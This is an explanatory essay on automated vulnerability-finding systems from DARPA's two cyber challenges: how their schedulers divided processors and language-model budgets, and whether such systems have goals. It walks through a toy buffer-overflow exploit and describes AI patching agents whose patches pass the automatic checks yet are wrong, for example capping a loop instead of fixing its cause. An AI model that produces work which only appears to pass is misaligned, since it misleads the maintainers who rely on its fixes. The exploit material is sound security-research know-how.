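# Where the goals lie in cyber reasoning systems: schedulers, compute budgets and agency

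## What is a cyber reasoning system, and why ask where its goals lie?

A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds security flaws in other software, proves they are real and patches them, without human help while it runs. The idea dates from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held from 2014 to 2016 by DARPA, a US military research agency. A second DARPA contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, brought in large language models and moved the work to widely used open-source software.

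Ordinary security tools do one job each. A fuzzer finds crashes, a static analyser flags suspicious code without running it, and a repair tool writes patches. A cyber reasoning system differs, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), because it handles the whole process from finding a flaw to producing a checked fix.

A system that combines these jobs also needs a scheduler, or orchestrator, to determine which program it works on next and how much computing power or money the work may use. The scheduler doesn't find flaws or write patches, but the parts that do can only run on the machines it assigns to them. That makes it a natural place to look for the system's goals, if the system has any.

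### One flaw, from crash to patch

In *Mechanical Phish*, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) describe the system of that name that they built, which came third in the Cyber Grand Challenge. They give a toy example of a flaw. The function say_hello() sets aside 20 bytes of memory for a name, reads whatever the user types and prints a greeting. It never checks the name's length, so a 24-character name fills the 20 bytes and overwrites the next four. Those four bytes hold the return address, which tells the processor where to continue once the function ends. The processor instead jumps to an address made from the last four characters of the name, and the program crashes.

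A machine can find this without understanding the code. One way is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to make it crash. Mechanical Phish used a fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop, which keeps any input that reaches new parts of the program and tries variations on it. Fuzzers easily produce overlong names. They do worse when the program first requires something exact, such as a particular number at the start of a file, because random variation rarely produces it. For those cases the team added symbolic execution, a slow technique that treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that pass the check.

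Large software seldom has one obvious entrance like say_hello(). A library for reading PDF files, for example, does nothing until another program calls one of its many functions. A harness is a small program that calls one part of such software and feeds it test inputs.

The next step after a crash is a proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrates the flaw when the program runs on it. The final of the Cyber Grand Challenge required a working exploit. Mechanical Phish replayed the crash symbolically and found that the last four bytes of the name became the return address. It then used a constraint solver to produce a name whose first 20 bytes were attack code and whose last four were the address of that code. The AI Cyber Challenge accepted a reproducible crash. Proofs were still the foundation of its scoring, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) explains, because they show that somebody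 can trigger the flaw. Maintainers of real software also want that evidence. Chin and colleagues report that the curl project closed its bug bounty after AI-written submissions swamped its reviewers with unconfirmed findings.

The system then writes a patch. For say_hello(), a sensible patch would stop reading once the 20 bytes are full. The system applies the patch, rebuilds the program, reruns the proof to check that the crash is gone, and runs the project's own tests to check that nothing else broke. If a check fails, it tries another patch. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, found some version of this loop in all of them, though one team left out the project's tests. Mechanical Phish had instead hardened programs with generic protections, without using what it knew about the particular flaw.

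A "tested" patch has passed the available tests, but it can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two fairly simple patching agents the flaws from the final, with proofs supplied, and two people reviewed the results by hand. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding tool running on a model from February 2025, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, and the reviewers rejected 20 of them. They rejected 26 of 57 such patches from the other agent, a minimal one specialised in security. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, a common error was to cap the number of rounds, which stops the loop without fixing its cause.

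Still, the whole sequence does work on real software. At the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2024, a system named Atlantis found and patched a real bug in the database engine SQLite3. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* reports that Atlantis's builders did not know beforehand that SQLite3 would be a target. According to Google Project Zero (2024), the bug was a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use memory through an empty address.

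In the newer systems, language models do much of this work, with varying degrees of freedom. A worker agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and tools within one assigned task. Given the crash in say_hello(), it might open the source code, search for other places that call the function and write a trial patch, in whatever order it chooses. RoboDuck, which came third in the AI Cyber Challenge, relied on such agents as much as its builders could manage. Buttercup, which came second, split the work into fixed steps and used a model only where conventional tools fell short.

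### Two contests

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, automated systems played capture the flag, a game that hackers normally play in teams. Each system defended its own copies of a set of programs while attacking its rivals' copies. The programs were custom binaries compiled for a stripped-down operating system with seven system calls, compared with more than 300 in Linux. More than 100 teams showed interest, and seven systems reached the final. DARPA supplied each finalist with 64 servers, with a total of 1,280 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory. The systems ran on stage for about ten hours while their builders watched, separated from them by an air gap.

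The final included eighty-two programs. Teams earned points for exploits and for sound defence, but a team that replaced a program with a patched version lost one round's worth of defence points, and slow patches lost points as well. Even a good patch could therefore leave a team worse off, depending on when the team deployed it and whether anybody was attacking that program.

The AI Cyber Challenge dropped both the fighting between systems and what Team Atlanta, its eventual winner, described as an artificial architecture. The semifinal used five real projects with planted flaws, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. Openwall (2024) reported that seven teams each won $2 million and a place in the final. In the final, in August 2025, their systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenge projects drawn from real software in C and Java. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing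 and $50,000 for calls to commercial language models. Nobody could reallocate the money once the run had started.

Some tasks covered a whole code base and stayed open for 12 hours, while others covered a recent change to the code and stayed open for six. Points for a proof or a patch fell steadily from full value at the start to half at the deadline, and a patch was worth three times as much as a proof. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and says that the teams together identified 86% of the competition's vulnerabilities.

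### Object-level work and meta-level allocation

Suppose a system has ten machines and two targets, each a program or code base to analyse. Target A arrived three hours ago. Fuzzing it produced two crashes in the first hour and nothing since. Target B has just arrived, and nobody knows what it contains.

Fuzzing A, fuzzing B and writing patches for the two crashes are all object-level work, meaning the security work itself. Meta-level allocation is deciding how much computation each piece of that work receives. One allocation would leave three machines fuzzing A, put one on its patches and send six to B. Another would permanently assign five machines to each, whatever happens. Neither requires knowledge of low-level details such as return addresses. But the choice matters, because if all ten machines stay on A while B holds an easy flaw, the system keeps losing points however good its fuzzer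 is.

Real allocations had many more options. One project in the AI Cyber Challenge final had 55 harnesses, each a possible target for fuzzing time, and several projects could be open at once. Chin and colleagues warn that a single run without budget controls can cost more than $1,000 an hour, and they call coordination and budgeting "core design problems, not implementation details". They are promoting their own budget-managing framework, which gives them a reason to take this view. The finalists' code is better evidence, because they found that every team had built its own machinery for tracking and capping its spending on language models.

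A fuzzer is easy to distinguish from a scheduler, but the two levels become harder to separate as workers get more freedom. A worker agent that gives up on one suspicious function and turns to another, for example, has in a small way reallocated its own time.

### Where the goals might lie

Goal-directedness here means the degree to which we can explain a system's choices by their tendency to bring about some outcome. It does not require consciousness or desire. A system can do difficult work with little goal-directedness, at least as a whole.

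That last point is the theme of *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report on what very capable AI might look like. Drexler proposes thinking of such AI as services. Much earlier writing had pictured it as a single agent with aims about the future of the world and plans for achieving them. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, and services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In the standard example, translation, the job ends when the system has translated the text. Knowing more history or chemistry would improve the translation, but it would give the system no reason to acquire more computers or protect itself from shutdown, and effort spent on those things would make it worse at translating.

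Drexler argues that a collection of services doesn't have to form an agent either. One reason is that there is no standard way to combine the aims of separate parts into one aim for the whole. Another is that the parts may work against one another, as when one proposes a design and another looks for faults in it, and the client may want this.

A fuzzer looks like a bounded service. So does a patch writer, which takes one crash, works within a time limit and a spending cap, and ends with a patch or a failure. Neither picks its next job, so something else must keep choosing what to work on, for 10 hours or 143, as results come in and points decline.

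Drexler could reply that coordinating other services is itself a service, which would make the scheduler one more provider with a limited task. That may well be right, but Drexler also grants that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and that services coupled together could begin to behave like an agent that nobody intended. He also says that when an autonomous system serves no outside client, it makes more sense to talk about its goals than about services. The fuzzer's client is the scheduler, and the scheduler's client is presumably the team, which could not give it any instructions during either final. That makes the team an unusual client, though not so different from someone who drops off a suit at the cleaner's and leaves the cleaner to do the work.

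In Mechanical Phish, two components made the choices. "Meister and Scriba were the brain of our CRS," write its builders, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues. Meister, the scheduler, read the state of the game and scheduled tasks. Scriba chose which patches and exploits to submit. The components that did the hard program analysis were simply called Workers.

The word "brain" alone is weak evidence of where the system's goals lie, because it is a passing metaphor in an engineering summary, applied to two components without argument. The same article's comparison with ordinary security work is more useful. In that work, a human analyst is the orchestrator, who hands tasks to tools and combines the results. The Cyber Grand Challenge replaced that analyst with automated strategy routines. The scheduler and the submission component therefore fill a role that used to belong to a person, who certainly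 had goals, but this does not show that the software has them.

Six answers are worth considering, and some of them could be true together.

- The goals lie in the scheduler, which selects among tasks as the contest unfolds.
- They lie in the worker agents. A language model on the trail of a flaw picks its own steps towards a result, with far more flexibility than a rule for sharing out machines.
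- They lie in the submission rules, the logic that settles which proofs and patches go to the organisers, and when. A finding earns nothing until the system submits it, so this part stands closest to the score.
- They belong to the whole system and to no single part. Chin and colleagues seem to assume something like this when they define a cyber reasoning system as "an autonomous agent".
- They belong to the designers. A few hours before the Cyber Grand Challenge final, the Mechanical Phish team decided that the system should submit patches as soon as they were ready. The alternative was to hold each patch back until the system had an exploit for the same program. The humans made that strategic choice, and the machine carried it out all day.
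- No part has goals, and neither does the whole. The scheduler follows its rules as a thermostat does, and "goal" is a convenient way of talking about it.

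## How did the Cyber Grand Challenge machines share out their processors?

### Cores, rounds and points

DARPA gave each finalist 64 servers, each with 20 processor cores and roughly 250 gigabytes of memory. The hardware stayed much the same throughout the final, but the number of programs that needed it varied. Shellphish, the team that built Mechanical Phish, explains in Phrack's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) that the organisers could introduce a program at any point. Up to 30 could be in play at once, and each stayed for at least ten rounds of at least five minutes.

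With 30 programs in play, an even split gives each one about 43 cores. Over the shortest possible stay of 50 minutes, that comes to about 36 core-hours (a core-hour is one core working for one hour). The average program could have received more, about 144 core-hours, if every core had worked throughout the final, which lasted about nine hours and 13 minutes and included 82 programs. An even split is only a baseline, because a machine might find one program's flaw after a few minutes on a single core and use all 144 core-hours on another without finding anything.

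The final ran for 96 rounds, the most that DARPA's *CFE Event Plan* (2016) allowed, at about 270 seconds of play per round with unscored breaks in between. Shellphish's article gives 95, probably because the referees numbered the rounds from 0 to 95 in DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016). Shellphish (2016) gave the number as 96 in a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference three days after the event, and Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final, also has 96.

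Teams earned points round by round, so speed mattered. Jack Davidson worked on Xandra, the system that came second. Davidson, in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, gives the formula for one program in one round:

score = 100 × availability × security × (1 + n/6)

Availability runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a patch slows or breaks the program. Security is 2 if no rival exploited the team's copy in that round and 1 if any rival did. The letter n stands for the number of rivals, out of six, that the team's exploit beat.

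A team whose copy of a program works perfectly and has not been exploited earns 200 points a round for it, or 400 if the team also has an exploit that beats all six rivals. Finding that exploit five rounds sooner therefore adds 1,000 points. Giving a program more cores raises the chance of finding its flaw early, but leaves fewer cores for the other programs.

Nobody could adjust a scheduler once play had begun. According to DARPA's *Event Information for Finalists* (2016), the systems had to boot ready to compete, might face several contests after the teams lost access, and would get no special notice that the real one had started. A hardware failure would not automatically stop play. The teams had little chance to rehearse, because practice sessions on the real interface lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds. A scheduling fault that took 20 rounds to develop would probably first appear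 during the real contest.

### Mechanical Phish's job cycle

Mechanical Phish is by far the easiest of the finalists to study because Shellphish released the whole system after the contest. As of January 2017, Shellphish knew of no other team that had done the same.

Suppose a program containing the faulty say_hello() function enters the game. Ambassador, the only component that communicates with the organisers, fetches the program and records it in the central database, Farnsworth. The other components retrieve it from there, because Shellphish designed them to exchange information only through the database.

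Meister, the scheduler, then reads the state of the game and collects possible jobs from a set of "creators". Each tool has its own creator, which is code that works out what the tool could usefully do at that moment. The fuzzer's creator returns a job to fuzz the new program, and the patching tool's creator returns jobs to make hardened versions of it. Rex turns crashes into exploits, so its creator returns no jobs for this program until something has crashed it.

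Meister sorts the proposed jobs for all the programs into one list by priority. It works down the list, sending jobs to Kubernetes, a system for running software on a cluster of servers, until the jobs take up the available processors and memory. Kubernetes assigns each job to a server, where a Worker runs it.

Eventually the fuzzer tries a 24-character name, which crashes say_hello(). The fuzzing job saves the crashing input to Farnsworth. The next time Meister asks for jobs, Rex's creator proposes one that tries to exploit the crash. If it succeeds, another job can test the new exploit, and Scriba, the submission component, may submit it. Shellphish's *Development setup*, a guide to running the system on an ordinary computer, similarly describes a cycle in which jobs that produce something interesting lead to more interesting jobs.

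On this description, the sequence from fuzzing to a finished exploit comes about because each creator searches the database for the kind of input it needs. No component holds a plan for the whole sequence. Meister only has to rank the jobs it receives, which doesn't require a representation of a crash as a step towards an exploit.

Meister also stores no state of its own. Shellphish wanted any component to be able to fail and restart without human help, possibly on another server. If Meister crashed, it would restart, read Farnsworth and collect jobs from the creators again, leaving alone any running job that they still marked as important. The database held the system's state, and the team protected it by running five copies on five servers.

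The coordinating work could be ordinary enough for people to do by hand. One practice session began without warning while the team was moving its database, so Farnsworth was offline. Rather than waste the session, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues started the tools manually and tracked the results on paper. They did a version of Meister's job this way for half an hour, though they presumably couldn't have kept it up for nine hours with 30 programs in play.

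### What set a job's priority

Shellphish writes that a job's priority depended on which tool it used and the current status of the game. A job's tool was fixed, but the game's status could change from one round to the next. Shellphish's articles explain the ordering with examples but don't give the actual numbers, which are in the code.

For example, Meister gave the exploit job for a crash a lower priority if the crash seemed unreliable, meaning that the same input didn't crash the program every time. The job's priority therefore depended on results, both what the fuzzer found and how the program behaved.

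Analysing a program also had no importance once the organisers had withdrawn it, because an exploit for it could earn no more points. The priority here depends on the contest's timetable, so it would drop even if the analysis were going very well.

An exploit could succeed either by taking control of a program or by making it leak secret data. Shellphish told the DEF CON audience that when its system, Mechanical Phish, had idle cores, it looked for such leaks by tracing its saved test inputs.

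When the servers were full, Meister killed running jobs with lower priorities to make room for a new job with a high priority. Shellphish had designed the components so that the system could stop one abruptly and lose little, and anything the component had already saved stayed in Farnsworth.

These rules would handle part, but perhaps not all, of the earlier example, in which target A had stopped producing results after two crashes and target B was new. Meister would rank the exploit jobs for A's crashes by how reliable the crashes looked. It would add fuzzing jobs for B, and it would stop giving priority to A's jobs if the organisers withdrew A. It is harder to decide whether two hours without results should reduce A's share of the fuzzing, and none of Shellphish's example rules would do that. They value a job according to the current state of the game, without estimating how likely it is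 to produce anything.

Shellphish's members also made several large allocation decisions themselves before the contest, rather than leaving them to Meister. For instance, the organisers let every team download its rivals' patched programs. With 30 programs in play and six rivals, that could mean 180 more programs to analyse. Analysing them was risky, because a rival could add code designed to crash an analysis tool or keep it busy for hours. The team therefore ran its compute-intensive analysis only on the original programs and processed the patched ones quickly. It didn't know of any team that risked doing more.

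The team took a similar approach to testing its own patches. Its measurements of how much a patch slowed a program differed from DARPA's by about 10%, and DARPA's figures varied from round to round, so the team decided not to use processor time on performance tests during the final. Its machine briefly checked that each patched program didn't crash on a few fixed inputs, such as the letter B or a blank line.

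Another fixed number governed how full Meister tried to keep the cluster. The guide describes a setting for the fraction of the machine's total resources that the system may use. The team had set it above 1 because, according to the guide, Kubernetes made its own scheduling decisions. This seems to conflict with the Phrack article, in which Meister "did not over-provision". Meister may have submitted slightly more work than would fit and left Kubernetes to hold back the excess, which would reconcile the two accounts. Either way, Kubernetes made scheduling decisions alongside Meister, but had no information about crashes, exploits or points.

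### Jobs that never ran

In the final, the servers' work did not match the allocation set by Meister's rules, because Kubernetes could not start jobs as fast as Meister queued them. Some of the hardware stood idle as a result. The team had noticed the problem a few days earlier and added workarounds, but had no time to fix the cause.

Kubernetes had made sense when the servers arrived. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, the team then had only a vague idea of what the finished system would look like, and wanted software that would assign resources automatically as needs changed. But Kubernetes was changing quickly, and the team periodically had to rewrite the base of its system to keep up.

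Mechanical Phish had a worse problem turning crashes into exploits. It found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15. Part of the gap came from an accidental line of code that made one of the exploitation tools refuse every target that consisted of several programs working together. Shellphish attributed the rest to scheduling problems it could not identify, which it lists among the known issues as "mysterious scheduling issues that cause exploitable crashes to be overlooked".

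A third fault stopped Mechanical Phish from analysing network traffic after the first 15 rounds. The job meant to keep the system up to date with recorded traffic tried to download the entire recording every minute, so it began to exceed its time limit as the recording grew. A five-round practice session would be unlikely to reveal this sort of problem.

These faults limit what anyone can infer about Meister from its output. If a crash sat in the database for hours without an exploit job, Meister may have ranked the job low, the creator may never have proposed it, or Kubernetes may have been slow to start it, and an outside observer couldn't tell which.

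### Xandra's pool of tasks

The builders of Xandra, a team from the University of Virginia and the software company GrammaTech, divided the cluster by function. According to Davidson, they gave 10% of resources to management, 10% to defence and 80% to offence. On 1,280 cores, that leaves about 1,024 for finding flaws and writing exploits, or 34 for each of 30 programs. Davidson doesn't say whether the software could change this split during play.

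Xandra used a bag of tasks, a shared pool of jobs from which each worker takes another whenever it finishes one. Faster workers therefore do more jobs, and if a worker fails, the others carry on. Davidson describes the design as "naturally self-load balancing". It keeps the processors busy but doesn't by itself determine which jobs should get a processor first, so every core could be occupied with useless work.

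Xandra used a filter to address part of that second problem. The organisers gave each team recordings of ordinary users interacting with the programs, which make good starting points for fuzzing. A single program could soon have thousands of recordings, many nearly identical. Xandra's symbolic execution engine, Grace, was far too slow to examine everything.

GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* explains how a modified copy of American Fuzzy Lop filtered inputs for the other tools. It ran each recording and kept the input only if it made the program execute code that earlier inputs had not reached. Grace and the other tools drew from the pool of kept inputs, so in effect a test that needed little compute determined where the more compute-intensive analysis would go.

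The test worked poorly on one sample program, which gave each user a random code, such as 5CF98744, and required the user to repeat it before doing anything else. When the gatekeeper replayed a recording, the program issued a different code, rejected the old one and answered every later command with an error. Thousands of varied recordings therefore looked the same to the gatekeeper, and in a simulation it let only the first few through. Grace would have received almost nothing to work on, although the recordings contained plenty of useful material.

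GrammaTech's engineers therefore programmed the gatekeeper to look for such codes. It compared the program's recorded replies with its new ones to try to identify the code, then replaced it with pieces of the new output until the program ran further. The fuzzer was fast enough to try thousands of substitutions. Besides serving a security purpose, this repaired the signal that Xandra used to allocate Grace's time.

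GrammaTech says that when Xandra found exploits, it found them very quickly, and that this speed earned it points. This is the builders' own judgement, and they don't separate the filter's effect from that of the other tools. Nguyen-Tuong (2018), in *Xandra*, adds that the system drew less power than any other finalist. It may have wasted less effort than its rivals or left more of its cores idle, and power consumption alone can't show which.

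### Galactica, Mayhem and the other finalists

Individual tools also allocated processor time internally. American Fuzzy Lop, for instance, sets how many variations to try of each input it has kept. Most variations exercise the same few paths through the program. AFLFast, an extension of the fuzzer, shifts effort towards inputs that lead down rarely used paths, using a rule called a power schedule.

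The team CodeJitsu used AFLFast in its system, Galactica. According to AFL++, a later fuzzer that adopted the same schedules, AFLFast helped Galactica to second place by number of proofs. The claim comes from people with an interest in the technique, and no version of Galactica without AFLFast ran in the final for comparison. The schedule is a clear case of meta-level allocation at a small scale. It controls how a fuzzer spends its time on one program but does not control how many cores that program gets.

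Mayhem, the winner, began as a research system that used symbolic execution, which has its own allocation problem. Symbolic execution follows a program down both sides of each decision that depends on the unknown input, so the number of paths can keep doubling until the machine runs out of memory. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, treats the active management of these paths as one of its two main technical problems. By the time of the contest, the name Mayhem also referred to a much larger system. On ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, one of Mayhem's builders recalls working on separate software that turned the symbolic engine's output into usable exploits.

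None of this reveals how Mayhem divided its cores among programs. The referees got one indication of its internal state when its exploits stopped counting, because in round 68 it was still sending proofs for a program that had left the game in round 51. Some part of the system was evidently using outdated information about the contest, but the log doesn't show whether that part was the scheduler. Neither the referees' log nor their rivals' accounts describe how the other three finalists, Rubeus, Jima and Crspy, allocated their processors.

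### Making allocation a reasoning task

Some researchers had already tried to make a security system choose its work more deliberately. *Meta-control for Adaptive Cybersecurity in FUZZBUSTER* (Musliner and colleagues, 2013) presents a system that looks for flaws in a computer's applications and repairs them before an attacker can use them. FUZZBUSTER had a growing collection of fuzzers and repair tools, each good at different things. Its builders gave the name "meta-control" to the part that decided which tool to run next and on what.

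FUZZBUSTER based the choice on how soon a repair had to be ready, how useful the flaw would be to an attacker, when people would next use the application, and how well each of its tools was likely to perform. If one program has a serious flaw but nobody will open it until tomorrow, and another has a milder flaw but starts in ten minutes, a list sorted by severity puts the serious flaw first. FUZZBUSTER could instead deal with the milder one first, provided it had a tool that was likely to finish within ten minutes.

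FUZZBUSTER chose tasks greedily, picking whichever looked best at the moment rather than planning a sequence in advance. Greedy choices are quick to make, which matters because a slow scheduler uses up the processor time it is supposed to manage. But they can go wrong when a task is valuable mainly for what it makes possible later. A long fuzzing run may rank below a quick repair, even if it would find several flaws worth repairing.

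FUZZBUSTER's successor, FuzzBOMB, entered the Cyber Grand Challenge but was not among the seven finalists. This kind of reasoning was therefore never compared with Meister's priority list or Xandra's pool on the same hardware, and it remains unclear whether the extra deliberation would have justified the computing time it used.

### What each scheduler could observe and change

The components called "schedulers" had rather different powers in these systems. The table shows what information each allocator had and what it could do in response.

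| Allocator | What it could observe | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Meister, in Mechanical Phish | Programs in play, stored crashes and exploits, running jobs, use of processors and memory | Which jobs ran, in what order, and which running jobs to kill |
| Task pool, in Xandra | Waiting tasks and free workers | Which worker did which task |
| Gatekeeper, in Xandra | Whether an input reached new code | Which inputs the slower tools received |
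| AFLFast, in Galactica | How often inputs took each path through a program | How many variations of each saved input to try |
| Meta-control, in FUZZBUSTER | Deadlines, danger of each flaw, use of applications, expected performance of tools | Which tool to run next, and on which problem |

Among the finalists in the table, Meister scheduled the widest range of work. It could compare an exploit job for one program with a fuzzing job for another, whereas AFLFast considered only one program at a time. Meister could probably also have used the score, since the organisers published every team's points after each round and Ambassador saved the data it collected to Farnsworth. But the priority rules that Shellphish describes don't use the score, so under those rules Meister would have ranked its jobs the same way whether Mechanical Phish was winning or losing.

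Each finalist had 64 servers, and its scheduler could not obtain more or buy time on anyone else's. The schedulers could leave hardware unused, and at least one system switched off one of its own servers. It did this through the administrative controls about 70 minutes into the final, according to DARPA, and the referees recorded no reason.

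## How did the AI Cyber Challenge finalists spend their cloud and language-model budgets?

### What the money could buy

Each finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge had a budget to spend, whereas Cyber Grand Challenge finalists each had a fixed set of servers. In the semifinal, the systems had little choice in how to spend the money because the organisers had already divided it by target. A system had four hours and up to $100 of language-model calls for each of the five projects, or $500 in total.

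In the final, the budgets of $50,000 for model calls and $85,000 for cloud computing worked out to about $940 and $1,600 for each of the 53 targets. The rules did not require an even split, so a system could spend $5,000 on one target and almost nothing on the next.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) set separate budgets for cloud computing and language models. Once a system exceeded either budget, nothing it submitted afterwards would count. A system that overspent on models after 60 hours would score nothing for the rest of the final, even if its fuzzers kept finding crashes without a model. Theori (2025), the company that built RoboDuck, points out that the amount a team spent did not affect its score. The best policy was therefore to spend as much as was useful while staying safely under both limits.

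The systems couldn't raise more money, and the guide barred them from using outside computers that the organisers hadn't approved. Their one way to spend cloud money on model calls was to run their own model on the cloud machines. Zhang and colleagues report that two teams trained models for this purpose, but only Team Atlanta used them in the final. Its system, Atlantis, set aside 64 cores on machines with graphics processors for a model that helped with patches.

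The organisers promised to announce the number of targets, the number that could be open at once and the size of both budgets at least 30 days ahead, but they kept the projects secret. Designers could therefore calculate the average budget per target in advance, but they couldn't tell which targets would need more. The targets differed greatly in size. The image library libexif had 16,000 lines of code and two harnesses, while the network analyser Wireshark had 4.9 million lines and 47 harnesses.

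The decline in points gave a rough measure of what finishing sooner was worth. On a six-hour target, a patch started at six points and lost half a point an hour, while a proof started at two and lost a sixth of a point an hour. On a twelve-hour target, they lost value half as fast. Paying extra to finish sooner could make sense, but the benefit was limited, because a good patch submitted three hours into a six-hour target still earned 4.5 points and a wrong one earned none.

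Teams had a better chance to test their budgeting than in the earlier contest, where practice sessions lasted half an hour. The organisers held three unscored rounds, which grew from two targets and $10,000 of model credit to 30 targets and $30,000, with up to eight targets open at once. Team Atlanta's *Atlantis Infrastructure* describes four more rounds that the team ran internally, using a collection of more than 50 test projects.

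### How Atlantis divided its model budget

In Atlantis, which won the final, a web server records each new target and starts a separate program, called a manager, on a dedicated machine. If the target were the file-transfer tool curl, for example, the manager would compile curl, find its harnesses, calculate how much money could be spent on it, and launch the modules that do the work. If one manager crashes, the others keep running.

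Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, the team's technical report, explain that a target's share depended on the total money left and the number of targets still to come. They describe the rule in words, and its simplest form would be:

share for the next target = money remaining / targets remaining

The report gives the number of targets as 55 rather than 53. Atlantis reserved $500 of its model budget for a special task, which left $49,500, so the first share under this formula would be $900. If the first eight targets spent only $500 each, $45,500 would remain for the other 47, and the next share would rise to about $968.

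Unspent money could therefore go to later targets, but if an early target needed $2,000, money reserved for later targets couldn't be used to cover it, even if those targets proved easy. The formula also doesn't depend on the target, so libexif and Wireshark would receive the same model budget if they arrived together.

The team reserved the $500 for assessing static-analysis reports, which the organisers sent out during the final for the systems to judge true or false. The team could easily predict the cost because it knew how many reports to expect. There were 13, so the reserve came to about $38 per report.

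The manager divided the rest of the budget by fixed percentages. Two groups of bug-finding tools received 37.5% each, and the patching module received 25%. One group, Atlantis-Multilang, worked on every target. The other was Atlantis-C or Atlantis-Java, depending on the target's language. The table gives the planned amounts, including the shares for a target that receives $900.

| Module | Whole final | One target |
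|---|---|---|
| Atlantis-Multilang | $18,562.50 | $337.50 |
| Atlantis-C or Atlantis-Java | $18,562.50 | $337.50 |
| Atlantis-Patch | $12,375.00 | $225.00 |
| Assessment of static-analysis reports | $500.00 | Separate reserve |
| Total | $50,000.00 | $900.00 |

Patching got only a quarter of the money, although a patch scored three times as much as a proof. One likely reason is that Atlantis didn't start on a patch until it had a verified crash, so the $225 would go unused on a target where it found nothing. The bug-finding groups had to work on every target. Team Atlanta says it based the percentages on its practice rounds. The builders had therefore decided how to weigh finding flaws against patching them, and the manager only applied their decision.

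### Access keys and other limits

Atlantis enforced each module's share of the language-model budget through LiteLLM, a proxy that forwards requests to the companies running commercial models and tracks the cost. When a manager launched a module, it issued the module a key for this proxy with its own spending limit. On a $900 target, the patching module's key would have a $225 limit.

A worker agent inside the patching module could choose which files to read, which model to query and when to give up on an idea. It could waste its whole allowance on a bad idea or get stuck in a loop, but it couldn't raise its own limit or use up the money for finding flaws. Chin and colleagues found that five of the seven finalists used LiteLLM. In Atlantis, every module depended on it, and *Atlantis Infrastructure* reports that it often needed rebooting because it couldn't keep up with the requests.

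The separate keys also restricted where unspent money could go. Kim and colleagues say that any unused budget for a target passed to future targets, but they describe no transfer between modules working on the same target. If Atlantis-C ran out while the patching module still had $200, Atlantis-C would apparently have had to stop making model calls. The rollover also didn't guarantee that the surplus would be used, and Atlantis finished with roughly $20,000 of model credit unspent.

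Besides their budgets, the finalists had to work within the model companies' caps on how many tokens, or pieces of text, a customer can process in a minute. Anthropic's standard caps were too low for the contest, so the organisers negotiated higher ones. The new cap for Claude Sonnet 4 was 1,775,000 tokens a minute, counting both input and output.

Atlantis then set internal caps so that no module could take all of this capacity. Atlantis-Multilang could use 1,125,000 tokens a minute, Atlantis-C and Atlantis-Java 375,000 each, and Atlantis-Patch 300,000. These caps add up to 2,175,000, which is more than Anthropic allowed, so the modules could still compete for tokens if all were busy at once.

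The manager also limited patching. Fuzzers often find the same flaw repeatedly, and paying for a new patch each time would soon exhaust the budget. The manager therefore reran each crash, compared it with earlier ones and requested patches only for those that looked new. It also allowed at most ten patch requests for each combination of a fuzzer and a sanitizer, a build option that makes a program report certain errors as soon as they happen.

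Fixed limits like these can fail on unusual targets. Zhang and colleagues describe a Wireshark flaw that one of Atlantis's own patching agents could fix in laboratory conditions. In the final, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each flaw so that it could handle dozens at once. Building Wireshark took most of that time, leaving too little to write and test a patch. The limit was reasonable for an ordinary project, but Atlantis did not extend it for a very large one.

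### How Atlantis divided its machines

The team reserved 20% of its cloud budget, $17,000, for shared services over a possible ten days. The remaining $68,000 came to about $1,240 for each of 55 targets. Kim and colleagues estimate that this would pay for about 1,500 cores on a twelve-hour target or 3,000 on a six-hour one. Both equal 18,000 core-hours, about 125 times the average available for a program in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

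Since points declined over time, it made sense to use twice as many cores for half as long. But eight six-hour targets running together could then require about 24,000 cores at once, compared with 1,280 for a finalist in 2016. Atlantis could use that many because it rented the machines and could give them up when the targets closed.

For each target, the manager first assigned five 32-core machines to patching, one for each patching agent, and three 64-core machines to itself and other shared work. It then split the remaining computing capacity equally between Atlantis-Multilang and the group for the target's language.

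Team Atlanta calls Atlantis-Multilang's method of allocating machines "space-based" and Atlantis-C's "time-based". Under space-based allocation, each harness has its own machine, and the manager chooses the machine's size according to the budget. If 550 cores are available, a project with ten harnesses can have 55 cores for each, while one with 55 harnesses can have only ten for each. No harness waits for a machine, and if the fuzzer on one harness fails, the others are unaffected. But a machine may spend hours on a harness without finding anything.

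Atlantis-C instead had a pool of up to 15 machines, each of which normally ran a task for 20 minutes before taking another from the queue. Each task paired one harness with one of three fuzzing engines, so Wireshark's 47 harnesses could produce up to 141 tasks. If all of them entered the queue, 15 machines would need ten rounds, or three hours and 20 minutes, to run each task once. That is more than half of a six-hour target.

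Each task had a weight. When the queue ran out, the scheduler refilled it by weighted random sampling, so tasks with higher weights were more likely to come up early, but any task with a weight above zero would get a turn eventually. The scheduler could also end a turn early if something important happened, such as the organisers sending a static-analysis report that pointed to one part of the code.

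Frequent switching wastes time because a fuzzer takes time to start. Atlantis-C therefore saved the useful inputs from each turn and loaded them when it returned to the same harness. It could also skip a switch if every task had had a turn, no weight had changed, and the number of turns each task had received already matched the order of the weights.

### What could change a task's share

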